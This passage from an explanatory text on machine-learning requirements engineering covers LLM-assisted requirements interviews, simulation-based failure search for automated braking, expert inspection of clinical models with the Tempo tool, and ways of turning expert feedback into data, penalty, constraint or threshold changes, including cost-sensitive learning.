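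Ahmad and colleagues chose the app because it was already at a late stage of development and they wanted to see what the team had overlooked. The participants said they had to reconsider most of the user needs after viewing the diagrams.

The team had never discussed which of the app's possible mistakes would be worse. The project manager thought that a reminder to stand up would irritate someone who was already standing, and might make them abandon the app, whereas nobody would notice a missing reminder. By that reasoning, the model should be judged by precision, the share of reminders that reach someone who is sitting, but the data scientist had been judging it by accuracy.

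Switching to precision might not have been enough. Ahmad and colleagues note that the data contained more sitting than standing or walking. Suppose there were nine sitting records for every record of standing or walking, and the model always predicted sitting. Its accuracy and precision would both be 90 per cent. But the manager's requirement depends on the share of standing and walking moments that the model mistakes for sitting, which would be 100 per cent.

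The manager's answer was also a guess about other people. No patients took part, and a doctor might care more about the missed reminders, since the app is meant to get people moving.

The study can't show how much the catalogue and diagrams contributed. The manager and the data scientist might have discovered their disagreement in any conversation about mistakes, and the study had no comparison team that discussed mistakes without the tool. Only two of the three participants gave feedback afterwards, because the data scientist was unavailable. One of the researchers had also co-written the paper that introduced the app.

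### Interview questions from language models

Interviewers have to listen to an answer and think of the next question at the same time, so they miss things. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could help, using transcripts of 14 interviews about how people find a flat, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. When GPT-4o received only the preceding conversation, online participants rated its questions about the same as the interviewers' own for relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they would encourage.

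GPT-4o did better with more specific instructions. Shen and colleagues drew on earlier research to list 14 common mistakes, such as accepting an unclear answer or leaving an assumption unexamined. GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions to avoid a particular mistake, and participants thought GPT-4o's question avoided it better in 68 per cent of 128 pairs. Avoiding all 14 mistakes at once was harder, and by GPT-4o's own assessment only one of 30 questions did so.

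The analyst may have been at a disadvantage because they hadn't conducted the interviews. More importantly, nobody answered the new questions, so even those that looked clear and relevant might not have uncovered a requirement.

In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI interviewer uncovers the requirements of simulated users. Each of 101 website projects starts with a vague request, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports, and has a hidden list of further requirements. The interviewer has up to 20 turns to find them. The table shows the share it found.

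| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Model told to avoid interviewers' mistakes | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Before interviewing a user, Jin and colleagues' system, OntoAgent, builds a tree of topics from descriptions of other websites. Broad aspects such as interaction branch into functions such as search, which branch into details such as sorting rules. During the interview, OntoAgent ranks the details by their relevance to the conversation, asks about the highest-ranked one, and drops branches that the user rejects. Adding only the tree to the plain model raised its result from 13 to 41 per cent.

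OntoAgent outperformed the model that avoids mistakes mostly on style, such as a site's appearance, and the two were practically equal on content. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which introduced the simulated projects, had already found that language models almost never elicit style requirements. A checklist may therefore have helped mainly by making the interviewer ask about style.

A hospital building its first triage model would have trouble copying this. The descriptions used to build the tree came from the same collection as the test projects, and no comparable library of triage models may exist. The simulated users also had a complete list of requirements, whereas some of a real nurse's requirements may be tacit or not yet formed. Jin and colleagues also had six students play clients, and the students rated OntoAgent's interviews 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness, against 5.11 for the next best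 system. But the students were following role descriptions, so their ratings provide little evidence about tacit requirements.

A language model can also look for needs that an interviewee implied but didn't state. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a system that did this with 12 interviews about cybersecurity work. On average, experts thought 75 per cent of the inferred requirements could usefully automate work or save time. The advantage is that people only need to recognise a requirement when they read it. But a feature that would save time isn't necessarily one that people need, and the figure doesn't show how many needs the system missed.

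Even a good interviewer can't ask about everything. In the Brazilian classifier project, Ferreira and colleagues found that most requirements emerged after modelling had begun, from experiments, model outputs and the work of connecting the classifier to other systems. People's answers may also change once they see outputs, which is known as criteria drift.

### Searching for failures in simulation

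Simulation lets a team put an early system in situations that would be rare or dangerous in real life. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use it in a framework called REAL, short for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". The framework rests on a relation that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in 1997:

D, S ⊨ R

In the formula D, S ⊨ R, D stands for the assumptions about the world in which the system will work, S for the system and R for the requirements. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the system behaves as described, the requirements will be met. For example, a hospital may require staff to examine every patient with low blood oxygen within ten minutes (R). Its system flags anyone with a recorded reading below 90 per cent (S). This is enough only if staff take the reading when the patient arrives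 and respond promptly to flags (D). If they take it forty minutes late, the requirement is not met, even though the software works as described.

In machine learning, S includes the training data, the trained model, its thresholds and the surrounding software. Many of the assumptions in D are implicit in the training data, so the developers may not know they are making them. REAL is meant to expose these assumptions through three repeated activities: identifying, analysing and mitigating failures.

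To identify failures, the team describes the possible situations with a set of parameters θ, such as the weather and a pedestrian's size. A grammar specifies which combinations are possible, and a search program favours those in which the system breaks a requirement. A failure counts if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

⊭ means that the requirement isn't met. Φ is the condition that the situation is realistic and within the system's intended use. For example, a car that fails to see a pedestrian in impenetrable fog may not be breaking a requirement if it isn't meant to drive in such fog.

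During analysis, the team groups similar failures and looks for what REAL calls an obstacle, a condition that prevents the system from meeting the requirement. For example, ten collisions might all involve small pedestrians. To mitigate the failure, the team can change the system, make the requirement more precise, or revise the stated assumptions. It then runs the search again, because a change that fixes one failure may cause another.

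### Automated braking

Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated REAL on a simulated car. An image-recognition model detected pedestrians, and conventional software applied the brakes when the model's confidence in a detection was high enough. In the first 25 runs, the model detected both adults and children unreliably. Further experiments varied one or two conditions at a time. With weather and clothing held constant, the model detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. It also missed children in fog, and the car braked late for at least one adult in bright clothing.

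They then tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | Better score on a standard accuracy measure (0.55, up from 0.47), but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
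| Brief further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower image processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra time, so this explanation seems doubtful unless the delay built up over many images.

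The 8 per cent figure comes from two collisions in 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 26 per cent. The results for gentle braking also don't include how often the car slowed down for no reason. Smooth driving was one of the stated goals, and an earlier change to the model had reduced missed children but increased unnecessary braking.

The car was required to avoid pedestrians from the start, so when the search showed that it missed a child, it revealed a violation of an existing requirement. The search also made the researchers define details they had left vague, including how visible a pedestrian must be and what the car should do when it is unsure. REAL can therefore help sharpen requirements, but a search that counts only violations of R can't reveal that R lacks a condition. If the hospital's list omitted the nurse's concern about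 patients in pain, a simulated patient in pain could wait for hours without the search counting it as a failure.

The grammar similarly limits which failures the search can find. The grammar in these experiments didn't include a falling pedestrian or a dog running into the road, so the search couldn't have found failures involving either until someone added them.

No real stakeholders took part. The researchers chose the goals, the assumptions and the remedies, and grouped the failures mostly by hand. Drivers, parents and road-safety officials might disagree about how much unnecessary braking is acceptable, and the study doesn't show how REAL would help them settle it. The study also didn't compare REAL with an ordinary development process. Engineers who saw the car hit every child might well have added more pictures of children without using REAL.

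A full simulation for the triage model would have to imitate patients, staff and their response to flags. A simpler test might also expose the assumption about when staff take readings. For example, the hospital could delete the oxygen readings from old records and see how the predictions change.

### Reading a model before anyone uses it

Experts who inspect a model directly can object to things that nobody listed as a requirement. A well-known example is a model of pneumonia risk that the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk on the case, the plan was to identify low-risk patients who could be treated without a hospital stay.

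Developers tried several methods on the same patient records. One produced readable rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because doctors regarded these patients as being at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their risk. Patients with asthma also tended to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that made the risk low. Treatment had changed the recorded outcomes, as nurses' triage decisions also do when they keep some patients out of intensive care.

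The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose workings are much harder to read. Caruana (2017) says the developers were able to discover the asthma pattern because the rules were readable, and argues that the neural network had probably learned it too. The developers could have tried to remove the pattern from the network, but they would still have had to worry about patterns the rules had missed. They decided the neural networks were too risky for real patients and chose a simpler, slightly less accurate model.

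Caruana (2022) reports that a later readable model also associated a history of chest pain or heart disease with lower risk. Caruana considers that model suitable for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, whereas a doctor needs to know what will happen if they don't. Someone can find the pattern by reading the model, but they need to know what the prediction is for to tell whether the pattern is a problem.

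### How Tempo works

Sivaraman and colleagues built a program called Tempo to make this kind of inspection possible earlier. They argue that domain experts usually see a model only after the team has largely committed to a specification, when changing it means redoing much of the work. This happened with the Pennsylvania sepsis alert that mostly flagged patients staff were already watching.

A data scientist loads time-stamped records into Tempo, then writes a specification with four parts: when the model makes a prediction, which cases to exclude, which inputs the model uses and what it predicts. The specification language is meant to be readable by people who don't program. For example, one short instruction counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit. In the tools data scientists normally use, this kind of calculation often takes several steps, and a small change in timing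 can require a different approach.

Tempo then trains a model automatically. If a clinician asks whether it would be better to predict readmission within 90 days instead of 30, the data scientist can copy the specification, change the target and compare the two models. These models are rough prototypes, meant to show whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Tempo searches for subgroups that experts can review instead of reading the whole model. A subgroup is a set of cases that fit a simple rule and differ from the rest, for example by having more positive predictions or more errors. In a demonstration with hospital records, patients with more than 20 past admissions were over three times as likely as average to return within 90 days. A clinician can see at once that staff would already know about these patients. Experts can also remove a condition from a rule to see how much it matters. Searching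 through many rules will turn up some differences by chance, so Tempo finds subgroups in one part of the data and reports their figures from another.

Tempo also raises an alert when a model may be doing something trivial. It trains a second model on only the five most important inputs and compares the two:

performance with five inputs ≥ 0.95 × performance with all inputs

If a model relies mainly on one or a few inputs and the others add little, its predictions may depend on facts that experts already know, or on an input that almost gives away the answer. The team may also need to exclude some obvious cases. A separate alert appears when a classification model correctly identifies fewer than 10 per cent of the cases in any one category.

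The 95 per cent rule is less demanding than it sounds if Tempo applies it to AUROC (another name for the AUC), the main measure in its case studies. Guessing scores 50 per cent on AUROC, so even five useless inputs would normally trigger the alert for any model that scores below about 52.6 per cent. The alert is more informative when the full model is good. It also doesn't show whether the five inputs would surprise anyone, so an expert has to look at them.

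### Browser tabs and intensive care

Sivaraman and colleagues tried Tempo on three projects. In one, a start-up that made a browser extension for managing tabs wanted to predict which tabs people would return to. The researchers used records of about 500 users' first 72 hours with the extension to build two models, one to predict a return after at least five minutes and the other after at least an hour.

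Both models had an AUROC of around 0.7. A team member with machine learning experience had expected better, because people make most of their visits to a few websites. That expectation was reasonable for predicting returns to a website, but the models predicted returns to a particular tab. The researchers trained another model during the meeting to predict returns to a website, and its AUROC was 0.83.

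The subgroups then helped the product manager define what the company wanted. In the one-hour model, users were much more likely to return to tabs they had opened more than 50 times, a pattern that didn't appear among the subgroups for the five-minute model. The researchers took this to mean that the five-minute model was picking up short-term habits, which the product manager considered less useful. The manager suggested predicting returns after more than an hour but before some later limit, since those were the tabs worth keeping open. The researchers set the limit at five hours, and the new model was about as accurate as the others. The original specification had no upper limit, so the discussion produced a new requirement, whether or not the manager already had it in mind.

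Another project used the records of roughly 14,000 intensive care patients with sepsis. Its model predicted whether a patient would receive vasopressors within the next eight hours. Doctors use these drugs when initial treatment isn't enough. A data analyst noticed that the subgroups with the most positive predictions always included patients who had already received vasopressors. Clinicians would know about that treatment, so the prediction wouldn't tell them much. The analyst excluded anyone who had received the drugs in the previous eight hours. A colleague then excluded anyone who had ever received them, which made the model slightly more accurate.

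A clinician who reviewed the revised model thought most of the subgroups made sense but objected to some of the details. One rule included a history of gout, which the clinician thought would never persuade anyone to start the drugs. The clinician suggested explaining the predictions with more familiar features, even if the model kept using whichever inputs worked best. Such explanations might make the model more acceptable, but they could also hide the kind of odd pattern that revealed the problem in the pneumonia model.

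### Predicting readmission from home health care

The third project's model was the least successful, although its requirement was the clearest. A team of pharmacy and medical data researchers wanted to predict which patients receiving health care at home would return to hospital. They had records from 2015 to 2018 for 7,537 patients of a large regional hospital system. At the end of each hospital stay, the model would predict whether the patient would be readmitted between two and 30 days later.

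The team planned about 40 inputs and built the first prototype with 23 of them, covering demographics and medical history. Its AUROC was 58.5 per cent. Given one patient who returned to hospital and one who didn't, the model would rank them correctly a little under six times in ten.

The researchers showed this prototype to two pharmacy experts in separate meetings of about half an hour. Both agreed that 30-day readmission was a useful target, since hospitals try to avoid the cost. But Tempo's alert showed that a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer was enough to make nearly the same predictions. One expert called this completely unsurprising and wanted to know about preventable causes, such as an imbalance of salts in the blood or a patient not taking prescribed medicines.

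The experts needed predictions that told them something new and that they could act on, much like the clinicians who received sepsis alerts. The original specification included neither requirement. In this project, the problem came up in two short meetings, before anyone had tried to deploy the model.

The team responded by building a model only for patients with kidney disease, to look for the causes of readmission within a single disease. Only 1,849 patients qualified, and the AUROC fell to 51 per cent, barely better than guessing. Sivaraman and colleagues concluded that the more useful specification was largely infeasible with the available data.

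That conclusion may have been premature. Suppose the team tested the model on a fifth of the 1,849 patients, with one hospital stay each, and a fifth of those patients returned to hospital. Chance alone could then move the AUROC by about seven points in either direction, so 51 per cent would not be clearly worse than 58.5. The first prototype had also used little more than half of the planned inputs. Rough prototypes save time by ruling ideas out quickly, but they can also reject one that would have worked with more data or better inputs.

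One expert then suggested identifying patients who should have gone to a skilled nursing facility instead of home. The other pointed out that insurance coverage often determines where patients go, so a prediction might not change the clinician's decision, though it could still help the clinician argue with the insurer. The team drew up a new specification that used the place of discharge as an input, to see which patients it made the most difference to. The project did not produce a viable model.

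Sivaraman and colleagues count the quick change of direction as a benefit, and it probably was one. The car-financing project went through a similar series of targets and ended with a cut-off that its best models could barely predict. But none of Tempo's case studies had a comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether teams found more problems, or found them sooner, than they would have with ordinary charts and a well-run meeting. The researchers did most of the initial data preparation and modelling, and the data scientists on the readmission team are co-authors of the paper. The researchers did not record how participants used the software, and none of the resulting models went into use.

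Involving experts early doesn't guarantee that the intended users will accept the finished tool. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a two-year field study of an algorithm for screening job applicants, in which human resources experts helped to select the data, define the outcome and assess the results. After the company deployed the algorithm, the hiring managers it was meant for rarely followed its suggestions.

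## Turning a discovered requirement into a change in the model

The pharmacy experts who saw the readmission prototype knew what they disliked about it, but the data scientists still had to work out what to change. A complaint in ordinary words can't affect training until a developer turns it into a specific change, and most complaints could be turned into several different changes.

Suppose the triage nurse compares two patients of the same age with the same symptoms. One has a blood oxygen level of 84 per cent and the other 89 per cent, but the model gives the second patient the higher risk. The nurse tells the developers that the model ranked the patients the wrong way round. The nurse may mean only that the model is wrong about these two patients, or may mean that a lower oxygen reading should never reduce the predicted risk if everything else is the same.

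### Kinds of feedback and kinds of update

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, call a comment on particular cases observation-level feedback, and a comment on how the model should behave in general domain-level feedback. They then sort the possible responses by the part of training that a developer changes. In supervised learning, training looks for

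θ̂ = the θ in Θ with the smallest total of L(x, y; θ) over all (x, y) in D

Here D is the dataset, L is the loss function and θ stands for the numbers that define one trained model. Θ is the parameter space, meaning all the models that training may choose from. A developer can change D, L or Θ, so there are six combinations of feedback and update. For the triage model they might look like this:

| | Change the dataset | Change the loss function | Change the parameter space |
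|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on particular cases | Correct these patients' records or collect more like them | Use the nurse's estimate of how costly each mistake would be | Add an input that separates patients the model confuses |
| Feedback on general behaviour | Add or remove records so that the data follow the rule | Add a penalty for breaking the rule | Allow only models that follow the rule |

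Chen and colleagues filled the six categories with existing methods, few of which were designed for experts without technical training. These experts may struggle to state a rule mathematically or not have time to label thousands of cases. The scheme also assumes that the developer can change all three parts, but a hospital using another company's language model usually can't.

Some feedback is too general to translate directly into a change in the model. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending. If the lawyer objects that the data include too few people from a minority group, the developer can collect more records from that group or give the existing ones more weight. But the lawyer may have only "a general sense of what the model should not do". Chen and colleagues suggest then asking the lawyer to judge pairs of cases and learning a rule from the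 answers, or letting the lawyer edit a simple model directly.

### One complaint by three routes

The developers could start by checking the records of the nurse's two patients. If someone typed a reading incorrectly, correcting it may be enough. But the records may be accurate, since staff immediately treat patients with very low oxygen, which keeps some of them out of intensive care. In that case, more records of the same kind would teach the model the same pattern.

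The developers could instead alter the data to fit the rule, for example by duplicating the records of patients who had low oxygen and went to intensive care. This makes the rule easier to learn but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. It also makes intensive care look more common than it is, which can worsen the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent have the outcome. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that rebalancing the training data for logistic regression models didn't improve the AUC and made the models strongly overestimate risk.

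The damage to calibration depends on the method and can often be repaired. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested models made of many decision trees. Deleting common cases harmed calibration about ten times as much as creating artificial rare ones, and giving rare cases more weight barely harmed it. Recalibrating the model on data held back from training restored calibration to roughly its original level.

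The developers can change the loss by adding a penalty whenever a lower oxygen reading reduces the predicted risk. The model may still break this rule where doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds. The penalty can also make predictions less accurate, or worsen something the objective still omits.

Developers can guarantee that predicted risk never falls as oxygen falls by changing the parameter space to allow only models that follow this rule. But the guarantee also applies to patients for whom the rule is wrong. Receiving too much oxygen can harm some people with chronic lung disease, so for them a higher reading may be more worrying.

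The nurse wanted the sicker patient to come first, but a model can also satisfy the rule without ranking that patient first. If the records do show fewer admissions at 84 per cent than at 89, the best-fitting model that satisfies the rule will tend to give both patients the same risk. To put the sicker patient first, the developers may have to change the target to how patients would fare without immediate treatment.

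### Penalties and hard constraints

Some rules have no exceptions, such as the one in the diabetes study by Giunchiglia and colleagues that a person's risk can't fall as the period gets longer. A developer can put a rule like this into the loss as a weighted penalty:

L′ = L + λR

L is the original loss, R measures how badly the model breaks the rule, and λ is the weight on the penalty. For the diabetes models, R could add up every drop in a patient's predicted risk from one year to the next, averaged over patients. A patient with a predicted risk of 12 per cent at five years and 9 per cent at six would add 0.03 to the sum. Since R doesn't depend on patients' actual outcomes, the developers can also calculate it for people whose outcomes they don't know.

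The choice of λ decides which model wins. In this invented example, the last three columns give L′:

| Model | L | R | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often breaks the rule | 0.200 | 0.010 | **0.201** | 0.210 | 1.200 |
| Slightly less accurate, rarely breaks it | 0.205 | 0.001 | 0.205 | **0.206** | 0.305 |
| Same risk at every horizon | 0.260 | 0 | 0.260 | 0.260 | **0.260** |

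With a small weight, the rule has almost no effect on training, while a very large weight produces a model that never breaks the rule but is useless for comparing a patient's short-term and long-term risk. A developer could not tell in advance, from the number alone, that 1 was a sensible choice.

A hard constraint avoids the weight by making violations impossible. The model could predict hₜ, the chance that someone who is still free of diabetes develops it in year t, and calculate the risk by year t as

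1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Each h is between 0 and 1, so another year cannot lower the risk. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe neural networks that similarly have logical rules built into their structure. These networks always satisfy the rules, and some also perform better because the rules give them extra information.

Many requirements are harder to build in. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should still state a non-negotiable requirement as a limit, and use a training method that aims for it, instead of choosing a fixed penalty. One such method, the Lagrangian approach, adjusts the weight during training:

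new λ = max(0, λ + η × (g − ε))

Here g is the current value of the quantity that the requirement limits, ε is its permitted maximum and η controls the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while g is above ε and falls while it is below.

Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights, and none reached the target without overshooting. A weight of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next one up, 2.15, gave at least 75. They also used the same 20 values as the step size η in the Lagrangian approach, and 15 of them hit the target. The Lagrangian approach was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. But each attempt requires a full training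 run, and a search in another experiment took seven runs.

Sometimes no fixed weight works. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x = 0.5. Minimising cos x + λ sin x doesn't give this answer for any fixed λ. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is lower than it needs to be and cos x is at its maximum.

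A stated limit also makes it easier to hold developers accountable, because anyone can check whether the model meets it. Developers who use a penalty instead can relax the requirement by reducing the penalty's weight, which can look like routine tuning. A model that meets a limit on its training data may still violate it on new patients. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that penalties suit preferences without a clear threshold, and that constrained training can be unstable.

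### When one mistake costs more than another

The nurse's original complaint, that the model missed patients who needed intensive care, was about how serious one kind of error is relative to another. If the model gives reliable probabilities, a developer can respond by setting a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is, as in the fire alarm example, without retraining the model.

Suppose a missed patient costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that a patient needs intensive care. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the patient doesn't need intensive care. Not flagging the patient has an expected cost of 9p. Flagging is therefore at least as good when

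1 − p ≤ 9p, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general rule for setting the decision threshold. If correct decisions have no cost, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss.

If triage model A gave risks of 0.3 and 0.2 to the two patients it missed, a threshold of 0.1 would catch both. If it gave both a risk of 0.04, that threshold wouldn't help, and the developers would need a model that was better at recognising such patients.

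People may find it easier to choose a threshold than a cost ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since the odds at 20 per cent are one to four. The developers could similarly ask how many false alarms the nurse would accept to catch one patient who needs intensive care.

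Costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan describes a bank that loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2 per cent if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4 per cent, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above about 23 per cent. It can use the same model for both payments and change only the threshold. A hospital could likewise raise its threshold on a night when false alarms do more harm because monitored beds are scarce.

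The other approach is to put the costs into training. For yes-or-no outcomes, many models use log loss. Weighting the positive cases by nine gives

loss = −9 × y × log(a) − (1 − y) × log(1 − a)

where a is the model's output, and y is 1 if the patient went to intensive care and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is q, the output with the smallest expected loss satisfies 9q/a = (1 − q)/(1 − a), so

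a = 9q / (9q + 1 − q)

When the true probability q is 0.1, the weighted model's output should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on that output therefore selects the same patients as a threshold of 0.1 on the true probability. If training fitted every probability exactly, the two approaches would give the same decisions.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays under several weights, including nine to one, and its outputs shifted almost exactly as the formula predicts. But unless the developers correct the outputs for the weight, a nurse who sees 0.5 on the screen will probably read it as a 50 per cent risk, when under the nine-to-one weight the true risk is 10 per cent.

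### Training on the user's costs

Because learning is imperfect in practice, the choice between the two approaches can affect the result. Autor and colleagues compared them in *Misaligned by Design*, using 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one condition or with no finding. For weighted training, they used a loss that counted one chosen condition 99 times as heavily as any other label. For the other approach, they trained on ordinary log loss and then adjusted the outputs for the same weights, using a version of the formula above for more than two labels. They ran each method five times and judged both by the weighted loss on test images.

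They repeated the comparison on everyday photographs with another kind of network, giving the extra weight to cats in one dataset and maple trees in another. The table shows averages over the five runs. The score for correct labels uses the same weights, and a higher score is better.

| Label with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Score for correct labels: weighted training | Score for correct labels: adjusted afterwards |
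|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every row, training on the user's costs did worse by the user's measure than training without them and adjusting afterwards. For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards reduced the weighted loss by 7 per cent, and its worst run (0.755) beat the best run of weighted training (0.796). Without the adjustment, the unweighted pneumonia model did worse than weighted training. The benefit of adjusting afterwards was smaller for the labels the models finally chose, and it disappeared for two conditions.

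Autor and colleagues explain the result through incentives. A model has to learn how likely each label is and then choose an output based on what it has learned. Weighting gives it the right incentive when choosing, but can weaken the incentive to learn. In a two-label version with a weight of 99 to 1, the best output is 0.977 for an image with a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia and 0.990 for one with a 50 per cent chance. These outputs are so close that learning to tell the images apart hardly reduces the loss. With the total weight held constant, splitting a mixed group into these two kinds of image reduces the loss by about a twentieth as much as it would without the weighting.

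This explanation is less convincing for very low probabilities, where Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive. Only 0.3 per cent of their training images showed pneumonia. In the two-label version, weighting makes the incentive to separate images with a 0.1 per cent chance from those with a 0.5 per cent chance about 1.6 times as strong. The real task had many labels, so the overall effect could differ, and the experiments didn't measure the incentive directly.

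Noise might also contribute. The training set contained only about 190 pneumonia images, and weighted training gave each one so much influence that the model could have learned their quirks. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because weighted training also did worse for cats, which were as common as every other label in their dataset.

The results may not apply to a triage model with two outcomes and a nine-to-one weight. In Caplin and colleagues' earlier pneumonia study, which had two outcomes, a model trained with a nine-to-one weight had a loss only about 0.1 per cent higher than one trained with a milder weight and adjusted afterwards. Autor and colleagues suggest that the problem grows with the number of labels. They studied only image classification, mostly with weights of 99 to 1, and did not examine fairness or changes in the mix of cases.

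Even if accuracy is the same, adjusting the threshold after training lets the hospital change the weight it gives each kind of error without retraining, and staff can read the output as a probability. Elkan recommended this approach in 2001, for the different reason that rebalancing the training data had little effect on the methods then in common use. The approach depends on good calibration. If a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment.

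### Requirements that no loss can meet

The threshold of 0.1 assumes that flagging a patient who needs intensive care prevents the whole cost of missing them. Suppose it prevents only a share e of that cost, because staff can't always act on the flag. Flagging is then worthwhile when

9 × e × p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + 9e)

The threshold is still 0.1 if e is 1, but it rises to about 0.18 if e is 0.5 and about 0.53 if e is 0.1. If no useful action is available, e is 0 and the threshold is 1, so the hospital gains nothing by flagging anyone, however accurate the model is.

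A prediction loss compares outputs with recorded outcomes, so it has the same value whether or not a nurse is free to respond. The hospital can estimate e, perhaps through a trial, and use it to set the threshold. But it can raise e only by changing what staff can do, such as by keeping a monitored bed free or agreeing on a treatment for flagged patients. Staff had no such action to take for many of the patients flagged by the second Pennsylvania sepsis alert.

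Other requirements also depend on the system around the model. Retraining the model can't make staff measure patients' blood oxygen on arrival. When a model fails a requirement in testing, Giunchiglia and colleagues recommend either reconsidering the requirement or handling it outside the model. In a self-driving car, for instance, the control system needs a safe response when the vision model labels a traffic light both red and green.

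Chen and colleagues note that an expert may also object to using any model for a particular decision, but they leave this case out of their taxonomy. The triage nurse might object to using one for patients who have refused intensive care, like the man with advanced cancer. The hospital could then exclude these patients from the model and let the nurse decide how soon they should be seen.
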